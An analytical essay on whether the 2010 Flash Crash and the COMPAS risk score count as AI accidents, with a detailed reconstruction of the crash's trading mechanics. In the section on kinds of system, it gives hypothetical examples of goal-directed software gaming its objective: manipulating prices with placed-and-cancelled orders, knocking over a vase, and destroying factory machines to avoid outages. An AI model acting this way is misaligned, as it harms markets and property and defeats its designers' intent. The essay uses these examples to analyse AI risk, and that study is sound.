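# Should the 2010 Flash Crash and the COMPAS Risk Score Count as AI Accidents?

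## What an AI accident is, and how programs come by their behaviour

Writers on AI risk often cite the Flash Crash and the racial disparities in COMPAS as AI accidents. In the Flash Crash, on 6 May 2010, US stock prices plunged and largely recovered within one afternoon. COMPAS is a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Most accounts describe the trading programs of 2010 as following written rules and COMPAS as a weighted questionnaire, and neither much resembles the neural networks that people now associate with "AI". Whether the two cases count as AI accidents depends on how "accident" and "AI" are defined, and people who use the phrase disagree about both definitions.

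### Accident, misuse and incident

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can arise when people design an AI system badly and put it to use in the world. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) credits their paper with setting the field's early technical agenda. *Concrete Problems* contains a narrow and a broad version of the idea, and the difference matters for older cases. In the narrow version, a machine learning system, meaning one that gets its behaviour from data, causes harm because someone specified the wrong objective, took too little care over the learning process or made some other implementation error. In the broad version, a designer had a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system produced harmful and unexpected results. Amodei and colleagues remark that this happens in almost any engineering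 discipline. Software that doesn't learn from data, such as a payroll program, could therefore have an accident in the broad sense.

Later writers have moved freely between the two. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) illustrates the danger of small errors with Mariner 1, an early 1960s spacecraft that it says was lost because of one missing hyphen in the code. In *AI Accidents*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Arnold and Toner (2021) use the Boeing 737 MAX to show how commercial haste leads to disaster, and say in the same sentence that the aircraft uses no machine learning.

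Misuse differs from an accident in that someone intends the harm. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) classifies a case as misuse when the user intends harm but the system's developers did not, as when criminals get a chatbot to help write malware. Some cases fall between the unforeseeable and the deliberate because they involve negligence or reckless disregard for harm that anyone could have predicted. Outsiders rarely learn what the developers knew, so Hoffmann treats doubtful cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. Some of the accidents counted this way are therefore cases where nobody could establish intent.

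*The AI Risk Spectrum* adds misalignment as a separate category, for AI systems that knowingly act against their developers' intentions. Amodei and colleagues have no such category. They count it as an accident when a system reaches its objective in a way its designer would have forbidden, because they judge accidents by what the designer intended.

"Incident" is a broader term than "accident". In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the intergovernmental OECD, Perset and Aranda (2024) apply it to any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. This includes harm from misuse, intentional or not, financial loss (as harm to property), and harm from the interaction of several AI systems. They class near misses as hazards instead.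 The AI Incident Database, a public archive built mainly from press reports, also includes near misses; Hoffmann counts more than 1,200 entries since its launch in November 2020. In the database's sense, an AI incident is harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part, whether or not anyone intended it. An AI accident is unintended harm from such a system's behaviour.

Arnold and Toner sort accidents into three types, following the safety team at the AI company DeepMind, and illustrate them with invented scenarios. A robustness failure occurs when unusual inputs make a system malfunction. For example, driverless taxis with face detection brake hard beside city buses that carry a concert advertisement showing the singer's face. In a specification failure, the system follows its instructions, but they leave out something important. During a wildfire, for instance, navigation apps send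 drivers down side roads that are quiet because the residents have fled. An assurance failure is a failure of monitoring or control. In this scenario, dispatchers in New York see their routing software sending ambulances from all over the city to a few hospitals in Queens, but don't intervene because its odd choices have always turned out well before.

None of these three definitions requires the system to have learned anything. For example, a one-line trading rule that trades on a mistyped price also has a robustness failure.

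### Four kinds of system

Suppose a fund owns 10,000 shares in one company, priced at $50, and wants software to settle when to sell them.

A rule-based program might contain the rule "if the price falls 5 per cent within ten minutes, sell everything at the best price on offer". People chose the quantity to watch, the threshold and the action. They may have looked at old price charts before choosing 5 per cent, but no procedure estimated the figure, and the program does not compare alternative actions. Anyone who can read the rule can work out what the program will do with any sequence of prices, though not what price it will get for the sale.

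With a fitted risk score, the fund's analyst collects several thousand past cases. For each she notes how far the share had fallen over the previous month (F, in per cent), how much it swung from day to day (V, in per cent), and whether it went on to lose another tenth of its value. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, then finds the weights that make the recorded outcomes most probable. Say the result is

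z = −3 + 0.1 × F + 0.5 × V, with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where p is the estimated probability of a further large loss. A share that has fallen 8 per cent, with daily swings of 2 per cent, gets z = −1.2 and p = 0.23. Had it fallen 15 per cent, z would be −0.5 and p would be 0.38. If the fund sells whenever p exceeds 0.3, it keeps the share in the first case and sells in the second. The analyst chose the two inputs, the outcome to predict, the shape of the formula and the cut-off of 0.3. The data supplied three numbers. COMPAS, as most accounts describe it, is a system of roughly this kind.

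A trained model could take in every trade and order of the past hour, together with the day's news, and pass them through a neural network with millions of parameters. Training adjusts the parameters a little at a time so that the network's forecasts come closer to what prices in the records actually did. People chose the records, the design of the network and the measure of error, and they may also have written the last step by hand (sell if the forecast is below $47). But training, not a person, determined which patterns in the order flow lower the forecast, and those patterns are spread across the parameters in a form that is hard to read.

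The goal-directed system gets an objective instead: raise as much cash as possible from the holding by Friday's close. It can place, split, delay and cancel orders on several exchanges, and it chooses the actions that would probably raise the most cash. It may sell in small lots over three days. It may also discover that placing large orders and then cancelling them pushes the price in the fund's favour, and if nothing in the objective counts against this, it is another way to raise cash. Amodei and colleagues make the general point with a robot that has to move a box across a room. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock over a vase in its way. Arnold and Toner describe a factory where managers who used to write commands for single conveyor belts tell new software to minimise unplanned outages on the packaging line. The software destroys the machines that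 make the chips, because a line with nothing to package never starts and so can never stop unexpectedly.

The boundaries between these four are not sharp. Logistic regression is mathematically a neural network with a single unit, so a trained model differs from a fitted score in being larger and harder to interpret. Rules can also produce behaviour that no one wrote out case by case. In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a study for the US Navy, Kroll and Berzins (2022) point to expert systems, an older form of AI in which people enter facts and rules of deduction and an inference engine combines them.

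Learning does not by itself give a program a goal. The price forecaster above only outputs a number. It becomes part of a goal-directed system when someone connects it to a procedure that searches through possible orders. Conversely, an older chess program with handwritten rules for searching and scoring positions selects moves towards a goal without having learned anything.

Any of the four could either sell the shares itself or only advise a trader to sell. Amodei and colleagues thought systems that only make recommendations had relatively limited potential for harm. Kroll and Berzins cite research that gives reason to doubt this holds generally. People in that research rated advice from a machine as worse than advice from a human, whatever its actual quality, but followed it more often.

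### What an investigator can check

The sale would go badly if the software sold the whole holding at $41 and the price returned to $50 an hour later. Kroll and Berzins divide the investigator's work into verification, which means comparing what a system did with its specification, and validation, which means checking whether the specification captured what the people concerned wanted.

Checking whether a program followed a written rule is almost mechanical. The investigator runs the afternoon's prices through the rule, finds that a fall of 5 per cent within ten minutes occurred, and concludes that the program worked as specified. Any fault lies in the rule, which treats every sudden fall as bad news about the company and makes no provision for a market without buyers. This is a specification failure, and the investigator can identify the line responsible.

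The neural network has no such line. Its specification is partly implicit in the data and in the objective that guided training, so no document states what the correct forecast would have been that afternoon. The investigator can still check much else, including the code around the network and the hand-written selling threshold. But to explain why the forecast dropped when it did, the investigator has to find out which years the training records cover and whether they include any afternoon like this one. Further testing of the network is of limited help. Arnold and Toner note that engineers can often test older automated systems exhaustively, or prove limits on their behaviour, but usually check only a sample of a modern system's decisions, which gives some confidence about the average case and little about the extreme one. The fitted score is an intermediate case, because its three weights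 are visible but whether they are good weights still depends on the cases used to fit them.

A goal-directed system can be hard to investigate even when its objective is short and fully written down. Kroll and Berzins observe that the explicit objective of a mathematical optimisation program does not specify which behaviour will follow, except that it will score well. The investigator has to reconstruct what other actions were available and why the chosen one scored highest.

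Written rules are not easier to check in every respect. Kroll and Berzins find that systems built from explicit modelling choices are easier to verify but harder to validate, because assumptions about the world are hidden in the design and correcting them means altering the system. They find the opposite for data-driven systems, where people can at least question how the data were gathered and measured.

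Verification can also miss a feedback loop, in which a system's output changes the conditions that it or other systems then respond to. Kroll and Berzins describe software that recommends engine repairs. Technicians carry out the repairs, the records of successful repairs go into the next version, and the recommendations appear to be confirmed. Several funds with the same 5 per cent rule would form another loop, because each sale would lower the price enough to trigger the next. An investigator who examined the programs one at a time would find no fault in any of them.

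### Three tests for calling something AI

Two people can agree on every fact about a harmful event but disagree about whether to call it an AI accident, because they define the term differently.

One test is technique, or how the system came by its behaviour. A strict version counts only trained models as AI, while looser versions also count fitted scores or even written rules. In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, an earlier CSET paper, Hoffmann and Frase (2023) do not set a fixed line. They think it should depend on what the researcher wants to know. Someone who studies the harms of algorithms in general may well include rule-based and statistical systems, while someone else may want only generative models. Once drawn, the line is still hard to apply in practice. The AI Incident Database's annotation guide tells users to answer "maybe" when they cannot tell an AI system from an automated or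 expert-rules one. Legislators have had to settle on their own definitions.

Another test is whether a system does a job that once required a person. Arnold and Toner define AI as the capability of machines to reason, communicate and make decisions as only humans could before. If a trader used to decide when to sell, then software that now does so counts as AI, whether it consists of one line or a billion parameters. This test reflects what matters to the people affected. But it also includes much plain clerical automation, and its boundary moves as people get used to machines doing the work.

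The third test is but-for causation, meaning that the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without the system. If the fund's manager would have telephoned a broker and sold at $41 anyway, the software made no difference to the loss. Hoffmann and Frase require that the harm would not have occurred had the system been absent or behaved differently, though the system need not be the only cause. They do not count a 2017 crash in Delhi, where a driverless metro train ran into a wall because staff had not set its brakes after maintenance. The train used AI, but the AI had no part in the crash. They do count a 2018 crash in Arizona as AI harm, because a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian after its model had trouble classifying someone crossing away from a crosswalk.

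An accident can pass this test even if the software was not the main cause. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, stress that federal investigators blamed the same Uber crash on the company's "inadequate safety culture". The car's operator had been looking at a phone, and managers rarely checked on operators' behaviour, though they were able to. Either a better model or an attentive operator might have saved the pedestrian.

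Definitions differ on how directly a system must cause the harm. The OECD definition accepts an indirect link, while Hoffmann and Frase require a clear chain of events from the system's behaviour to the harm. The AI Incident Database publishes their criteria next to its own records but states that not every incident meets them, so an entry there does not establish what part the software played.

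## How the two events came to be listed as AI failures

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, included both events in a list of AI failures in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), a paper on what AI safety can learn from computer security. The paper's co-author, "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, appears to be a joke. The list has sixteen one-line entries, from 1959 to 2016.

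The entry for 2010 reads "Complex AI stock trading software caused a trillion dollar flash crash." One of the six entries for 2016 reads "AI designed to predict recidivism acted racist." The 2016 entry does not name COMPAS, but its footnote cites a Gawker article about a program that judges use to predict future crimes, and the news organisation ProPublica had reported racial disparities in COMPAS that same year. The footnote to the Flash Crash entry gives the same Gawker address, presumably through a copying error, so the list gives no separate source for the claim about AI trading software. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker cite Wikipedia's article on the Flash Crash in their introduction, where they blame "intelligent trading software" for market crashes.

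The rest of the list is very mixed. It includes a digital assistant that was told "call me an ambulance" and began calling its user Ambulance, a robot that handled car parts and killed a man, and a world-champion-level Go program that lost a game.

### The list's own criteria

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker say that most AI failures reported in the media turn out, on closer examination, to have other causes. They say they kept only "failures of intended intelligence", meaning mistakes that come from the intelligence the designers wanted the system to show. They left out failures caused by hacking or other intentional acts, and listed only the first occurrence of each kind of failure. They also excluded accidents with ordinary software and industrial robots, because the intelligence of those systems plays no direct part in the harm. Yet they included a robot that handled car parts at a Volkswagen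 plant, and they don't explain in the entry how its intelligence went wrong.

The Flash Crash does not fit these criteria easily. According to *Large-scale Complex IT Systems* (2011), the official report by the US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, identified the trigger as a single $4.1 billion sale of futures contracts, made with unusual urgency on behalf of a fund-management company. The paper finds no software bug behind the collapse. Separate firms' programs interacted and produced conditions that none of their owners or developers had foreseen.

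If that is right, it is unclear whose intended intelligence failed. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker draw a general rule from their list: an AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X. A program designed to sell futures contracts has not failed to do X if it sells them. One could reply that its designers wanted it to sell sensibly, and that an intelligent seller would have slowed down as the price collapsed. On that view, the entry records a specification failure. But then the software lacked a certain kind of intelligence, rather than making a mistake with intelligence it had.

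The list excludes failures with intentional causes. In 2015, the year before it appeared, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the futures market and contributing to the crash. The charge did not prove that he had done so, and manipulation could have contributed to the crash without causing it. The exclusion was still a reason to mention the allegation, but the entry leaves it out.

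COMPAS fits the criteria better. Its designers built it to predict, the complaint concerned its predictions, and the complaint did not depend on anyone intending harm. The entry's wording is more doubtful than its inclusion. COMPAS produces a number and a judge decides what to do with it, so "acted racist" treats the score and the decision as the same thing. People also dispute whether unequal errors between groups count as a failure to predict. The entry is dated 2016, when the press covered the story, although courts had already used the score for years.

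Yampolskiy and Spellchecker acknowledge that, on the most extreme interpretation, any software with as much as an "if statement" is a narrow AI (one that does a single kind of task), and all its bugs are AI failures. Their footnote cites Wikipedia's list of software bugs. On this reading, the timeline would include the loss of Mariner 1 and decades of errors in payroll and banking programs. They do not adopt this interpretation, but they never say where the boundary lies between it and "intended intelligence", and the trading programs of 2010 fall somewhere between the two.

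### Counting again by kind of system

What counts as an AI failure matters because Yampolskiy and Spellchecker use the list as evidence. They find an exponential trend in it and predict that AI failures will become more frequent and more severe as AI becomes more capable. The list has three entries from 1983 or earlier, none from 1984 to 2009, three from 2010 to 2014, and ten from 2015 and 2016. Removing the systems that did not learn could change this pattern.

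The paper describes only two of the sixteen systems as neural networks. The 2013 entry is about "object recognition neural networks" that detected phantom objects in images of noise, and the introduction calls the Go program a deep neural network.

Three systems almost certainly did not learn the behaviour that put them on the list. The General Problem Solver, the entry for 1959, searched for solutions with methods that its designers had written. Most accounts describe the trading programs of 2010 as following written rules. The third is the Soviet early warning system that reported an American missile attack in 1983, which an officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged to be a false alarm. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, attribute that alarm to a rare technical malfunction and imagine how much worse it could have been "if an AI had been in control".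 So they treat the alarm as an event without AI, although the 2016 list counts it as an AI failure.

COMPAS is a fitted risk score and needs its own row. The paper does not give the technique for the ten remaining entries. Four of them probably involved trained models: the photo-tagging software, the email reply generator, the self-driving car and the Twitter chatbot. The other six may or may not have. The 1982 entry, for instance, is Eurisko, a program that could revise its own rules of thumb. That is a kind of learning, but it has little in common with fitting parameters to data.

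| What counts | To 1983 | 2010–2014 | 2015–2016 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole list | 3 | 3 | 10 | 16 |
| Without the three systems that did not learn | 1 | 2 | 10 | 13 |
| Without those three and COMPAS | 1 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| Only systems that probably involved a trained model | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Only the two that the paper calls neural networks | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Removing the doubtful entries makes the recent cluster more prominent, because most of the systems removed are old. The ten entries from 2015 and 2016 make up 63 per cent of the whole list and 77 per cent of the list without the three. If only the probable trained models are kept, six entries remain, all from 2013 or later. Six events in four years may show that trained models had begun to reach the public, but they cannot show a trend since 1959. The timeline goes back that far because it includes older systems, largely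 as a result of retrospective labeling or a broad definition of AI.

How Yampolskiy collected the examples also limits what any version of the count can show. He thanks his Facebook and Twitter contacts for supplying examples, and people asked in 2016 would mostly have remembered events from 2015 and 2016. The list includes only the first occurrence of each kind of failure, so even a complete list could not measure how often failures happen. The count does not adjust for the number of systems in use, which may have grown faster than the number of failures.

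### Instance, precedent and analogy

Later writers on AI risk repeatedly cited the Flash Crash, but they did not all make the same claim about it. A writer who cites it as an instance, as in the 2016 list, claims that it was an AI failure. The crash belongs in a count of AI failures only if this claim is true, and the claim is false if the software was not AI. A writer who cites it as a precedent claims that a mechanism that could make AI systems fail has already operated in simpler ones. The mechanism has to be the same, but the software need not have been AI. A writer who uses it as an analogy claims only that it resembles an AI failure in some way that helps readers picture the danger.

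Nick Bostrom discussed the crash in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), two years before the list. One lesson he drew was that a program keeps following an instruction after the assumption behind it stops being true. That lesson applies to any program that follows instructions, however it acquired its behaviour, so it makes the crash a precedent for AI accidents. But the discussion appears in a chapter that surveys the AI of the time, which makes it easy to read the crash as an AI accident itself.

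Hendrycks and colleagues use the crash in an argument about automated warfare. If several countries let machines retaliate without a human decision, a false alarm in one of them could set off attacks and counter-attacks too fast for anyone to stop. They call this a flash war and cite the Flash Crash as evidence of how quickly an error in an automated system can escalate. They write of "automated trading algorithms" and never call these AI. They also point out that the market recovered quickly and the victims of a war would not, which weakens the parallel. The crash is a precedent for the feedback loop, but its application to weapons rests on analogy.

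Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) present the crash in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* as a historical example of destabilising dynamics among "autonomous agents". In their case study, they report that trading volume rose to almost eight times its level at the same hour of the previous day, and that later research found high-frequency trading algorithms had contributed to the crash without causing it. In a footnote elsewhere, they say they tend to reserve the word "agent" for more autonomous and goal-directed systems. The trading programs, as most accounts describe them, would not meet that standard.

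Even so, they give a reason why the mechanism might carry over. Programs with similar strategies that respond to the same signals will all try to sell at once, and the danger could grow if a few large AI models made the decisions for vast numbers of seemingly different agents. This is an argument from precedent, so the programs of 2010 need not have been AI, but the loop must work in much the same way when the participants can change their strategies. Hammond and colleagues treat that as a harder case because the strategies then become variables along with the orders and prices.

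*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), by Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, uses "agent" in a stricter sense. It defines a multi-agent system as a network of autonomous AI agents that make independent decisions and can adapt to one another, and adds that modern systems use agents capable of flexible reasoning. Trading programs that follow written rules would not qualify, so under this definition the Flash Crash could be a precedent for failures among AI agents, but not an example of such a failure.

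*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses the terms more loosely. Chin pairs each of six catastrophic risks with a historical event under the heading "analogous historical precedence". He pairs biological weapons with the American anthrax letters of 2001, and says that modern AI was not involved. He pairs cyberattacks with Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, and says that modern AI was probably not involved. He pairs gradual loss of control with the Flash Crash but adds no such note. He first describes "algorithms" that interact in unforeseen ways, and a few lines later says the crash showed what the deep entrenchment "of AI into a system" can lead to.

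The Flash Crash is a loose fit even as a precedent. In Chin's scenario of gradual loss of control, AI takes over paid work until people can no longer afford their basic needs. Share prices collapsed in 2010 without anyone first having to lose a job or income. The two cases are analogous in that automation spread over years and then trouble came suddenly.

Papers from 2026 differ in the same way. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026), a paper about markets in which AI makes traders behave alike, comes close to treating the crash as an example of this. It traces the cascade to stop-loss orders and risk-management algorithms at several institutions. A stop-loss order is one of the simplest trading rules, an instruction to sell if the price falls to a set level. The paper estimates from trade-by-trade data that a measure of similarity among the algorithms was 0.85 during the crash, compared with 0.45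 in calm markets. Human sellers also behave more alike in a panic, so the rise was not necessarily caused by AI, or even by automation.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites the 2010 crash as a precedent, describing it as a cascade in which participants responded correctly to their inputs and together amplified a shock that none of them had caused alone. The paper then tests this mechanism with trading agents built on large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. With 400 agents that sell when prices fall, a crash on the scale of 2010 deepened from 9.2 to 17.3 per cent, without an attacker or a compromised agent. This supports the precedent better than resemblance alone, though the result depends on the agents' model responding to falling prices by selling.

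### COMPAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

COMPAS requires less of this sorting, because a biased score looks like an AI failure once one grants that a fitted formula is AI. Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* (2020) devotes a good part of a chapter to COMPAS and places it in a long line of formulas for predicting parole violations, which goes back to the first half of the twentieth century. That history, which the one-line entry of 2016 leaves out, shows that the problem is older than machine learning.

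Policy writing often cites cases like COMPAS without describing the technique involved. Arnold and Toner's list of accidents that have already involved AI systems includes an algorithm that many hospitals used to identify high-risk patients and that proved to be racially biased. They do not say how it worked, so the reader cannot tell whether it was a trained model or a formula with a handful of weights.

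Arnold and Toner were more careful with the Boeing 737 MAX, noting that it uses no machine learning. They mention it in a list of conditions that make severe AI accidents more likely, because Boeing rushed its development and testing to compete with an Airbus model, and two of the planes crashed. They say beforehand that the list is based partly on past AI accidents and partly on accidents with other technologies, and their remark makes clear that the aircraft belongs to the second group. The remark takes up only half a sentence and doesn't weaken their argument, because haste can cause failures in both aircraft and AI systems.

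Hendrycks and colleagues use the same crashes, in which 346 people died, to make the same point about competition. Without mentioning machine learning, they list the aircraft's flight-control software alongside the Ford Pinto, a car with a badly placed fuel tank, and the gas leak at Bhopal, then ask the reader to imagine similar pressures on AI companies. Nobody would take the Pinto for an AI accident, so the passage doesn't need an explicit caveat. The Flash Crash, by contrast, usually appears among AI systems, and a reader who knows little about trading software has no reason to suspect that it differs from them.

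### How the retellings drift

Some later accounts depart from the official findings on both what happened and what to call it. The clearest case is *AI and the stock market* (2025), a London School of Economics article on the research of Maximilian Goehmann, a doctoral student there. It describes the crash as "the result of small data errors entering the system". It later attributes the crash to a large automated sell order and the rapid reactions of high-frequency trading systems, which is much closer to the regulators' account. In the article, Goehmann himself describes many algorithms with similar settings triggering each other. The article seems to attribute the crash to small data errors because Goehmann studies such errors in market data.

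Hendrycks and colleagues also make a smaller change, to the trigger. They write that the feedback loop amplified "ordinary market fluctuations", but in the official account the trigger was an unusually urgent sale worth $4.1 billion. The difference matters to their argument because a system that can collapse from ordinary fluctuations is more dangerous than one that needs a large shock. They also refer to an error in an automated system, which would better describe what happened at the trading firm Knight Capital in August 2012. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* recounts that the firm's software sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and that the firm lost over $460 million.

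Nearly every version cites a trillion dollars, which is the loss in market value at the worst moment. Most of that loss was temporary, and *Large-scale Complex IT Systems* notes that share prices returned to within a few percentage points of their earlier levels. The 2016 list's phrase "a trillion dollar flash crash" omits this recovery.

Writers even disagree about what a single study found. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) cites Kirilenko and colleagues (2017) when it describes the crash as "largely attributed to the rise of algorithmic trading". Hammond and colleagues cite the same study for the finding that the algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Part of the conflict comes from the word "algorithm", because both the high-frequency traders and the firm that placed the $4.1 billion sale used programs to trade that afternoon.

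## The 2010 Flash Crash: what the trading programs did

The $4.1 billion sale consisted of E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors use them to bet on the whole stock market or to insure themselves against a fall in it. The contracts trade only on an electronic exchange that CME Group runs in Chicago, so a single set of records covers every trade. The main official account of the afternoon is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), written by the staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares. The commissions themselves expressed no view on its findings.

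### The afternoon of 6 May

Share prices had been falling for much of the day, largely because of fears about Greek government debt. The CFTC and SEC found that the value of E-mini buy orders waiting on the exchange also fell, from nearly $6 billion early in the day to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m. New York time.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts as a hedge for shares it owned. The regulators' staff did not name the company, but an Associated Press source identified it as Waddell & Reed, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* (2010). The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very often and hold few positions for long. They built up a combined position of about 3,300 contracts. Other buyers were arbitrageurs, who bought E-minis and at the same time sold shares, or funds that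 track the same index, to profit from the gap between the two prices. Their trades carried the selling from the futures market into the stock market.

Between 2:41 and 2:44 the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 of their contracts, and the E-mini price fell about 3 per cent. Then buyers almost disappeared. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, many of them with each other, but ended up holding only about 200 more. The price dropped another 1.7 per cent.

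At 2:45:28 the waiting buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the level at the start of the day, and the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its level before the fall. The sell program kept running after the pause. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, while the price was rising.

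The Dow Jones index of thirty large companies was down almost 1,000 points at its lowest and closed 348 points down. Vecellio (2014) reports that about 600 points of the larger drop happened in five minutes, in *High Frequency Trading, Accident Investigation, and the 6 May 2010 Stock Market*, an analysis for the American non-profit research organisation MITRE. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) write in *The Flash Crash* that the index fell the whole 1,000 points in four and a half minutes, but that figure seems to include losses from earlier in the day.

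### Selling at 9 per cent of volume

Each minute, the sell program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 900 in the next, and if 50,000 changed hands, it would sell 4,500. The program's rule set no minimum price or time.

Volume, however, measures how often contracts change hands, not how many people want to keep them. Suppose the program sells 900 contracts to a high-frequency trader, who sells them to another within seconds, until they have changed hands ten times. The exchange records a volume of 9,000. Because of those trades alone, the program sells 810 more contracts in the next minute, although nobody has yet agreed to hold the first 900.

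To see how the effect builds up, suppose that all other business in the market stays at 10,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands k times within the minute. Then

next sale = 0.09 × (10,000 + k × last sale).

| Times each contract changes hands (k) | Sold in minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 | Market volume in minute 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 981 | 988 | 989 | 10,989 |
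| 5 | 900 | 1,305 | 1,487 | 1,569 | 17,846 |
| 10 | 900 | 1,710 | 2,439 | 3,095 | 40,951 |

If the first buyers keep the contracts (k = 1), the program levels off at just under 1,000 contracts a minute. With k = 5 it levels off at about 1,640, and with k = 10 at 9,000. If k is above about 11 (1 divided by 0.09), the program keeps speeding up until it has sold everything. The number of people who want to hold the contracts is the same in every row. By the fourth minute of the last row, three quarters of the market's volume is trading in contracts the program sold.

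On the actual afternoon, the program sold about 2,600 contracts a minute on average before the pause. Volume rose partly because other investors were trading heavily, and some of the resale took longer than a minute. But the CFTC and SEC describe the same mechanism, in which the program sold faster as volume rose, before buyers who would hold the contracts had absorbed what it had already sold.

The company had handled an earlier sale of at least this size differently. It combined manual trading with several algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May it completed the whole sale in about 20 minutes. Writing in the trade press, Daly called the program a "fire-and-forget algorithm" in *The Telltale Trade* and questioned whether it was wise to push so large an order through so quickly.

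### Five seconds without trading

The pause also came from a written rule, the exchange's "stop logic", which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues describe in *The Flash Crash* (2017), their study of E-mini trading records. The rule applies when a chain of stop-loss orders would move the price beyond a set range, which for the E-mini was 6 index points in either direction. The exchange then stops completing trades for a fixed time. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders, and the market reopens with an auction that sets a single starting price.

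CME Group (2010) credits the pause with giving buyers time to return. The timing supports this, since the price stopped falling as soon as trading resumed. But the price may already have been low enough to attract buyers, and one episode is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

The pause applied only to the E-mini. Individual shares continued to trade, and some of the worst prices came after the futures had begun to recover. Market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell, mostly used automated systems. Many of these systems stopped when prices moved beyond preset limits, so that staff could check what was happening. Some firms then resumed trading but offered less attractive prices, and others withdrew.

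So few real offers to buy remained that some sell orders were matched with "stub quotes". Market makers posted these offers, at absurd prices such as one cent, to meet a formal duty to quote a price at all times. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of 2:40. Many of the orders behind these trades came from ordinary investors, and the exchanges later cancelled the trades.

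### Was the big sale to blame?

CME Group objected to the official account the day after the staff finished it. It pointed out that 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of the 5.7 million traded that day, that the program had sent its orders in small pieces, and that nobody else could see how much more it had to sell. More than half of the sale took place while the market was rising. In the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, Waddell & Reed accounted for less than 5 per cent of all sales. CME Group also saw the 9 per cent rule as a way to adapt to the market. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* quotes a similar defence from Waddell & Reed, which believed that it was one of about 250 firms trading E-minis during the sell-off and that the market normally absorbed sales of this size easily.

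These figures do not contradict the regulators'. The program sold 40,000 contracts after 2:45, a little over half of the 75,000. The 5 per cent is also roughly what the rule would produce when volume is rising fast, because the program sells 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, the program's share of the current minute's volume is 4.5 per cent.

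But a share of all sales is a poor measure of pressure on the price, because most of those sales were by traders who soon bought again. Kirilenko and colleagues separated these traders from the rest by sorting more than 15,000 accounts according to how much each traded and how much it still held at the end of the day. During the fall, from 2:32 to the pause, investors reducing their holdings sold 33,944 more contracts than investors adding to theirs bought. The program sold about 35,000 in the same period, so its sales were a small part of the trading but about as large as the whole imbalance. This answers the argument that the sale was too small to matter, though it does not prove that prices would have held up without it, since other investors would then have behaved differently.

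Researchers also disagree about how the program sold. A sell order can either accept a price that a buyer has already offered, which uses up waiting buy orders and tends to push the price down, or name a price and wait for a buyer. Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the program used only the second kind of order. Kirilenko and colleagues report that Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the program's own trades, found that half its orders were of the first kind. Menkveld and Yueshen also argue that the link between the E-mini and the main fund that tracks the same index may have broken down during the crash. If so, arbitrageurs could no longer spread the selling across the two markets, which would help explain why a sale of this size did so much damage.

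CME Group (2015) later went further, saying that both it and the regulators had concluded that the futures market did not cause the crash. This is hard to reconcile with the 2010 report, which placed the triggering event in that market. CME Group has a commercial interest in the answer, as Waddell & Reed had, but its figures could still be right.

### The high-frequency traders

The other main suspects were the high-frequency traders. Kirilenko and colleagues identified accounts that traded a lot on the three days before the crash but kept their holdings close to zero. They called the sixteen most active accounts "High Frequency Traders" and the rest "Market Makers". They compared second-by-second changes in each group's holdings with changes in the price, and tested whether the relationship was different during the crash. While prices fell, the relationship hardly changed for the High Frequency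 Traders, but it did change for the Market Makers.

The sixteen accounts traded on 6 May in much the same way as on the three days before, but far fewer buyers were waiting, so the same behaviour could do more harm. On those earlier days, the accounts made 34 per cent of the sales that accepted a buyer's waiting offer, and their share rose to 55 per cent in the last 100 contracts sold before the price ticked down. They took the last good offers before the price moved, at the expense of slower traders. They also could not absorb a large sale. Their combined holdings never went above about 4,000 contracts, and they sold about 2,000 shortly before the pause, as the price fell sharply.

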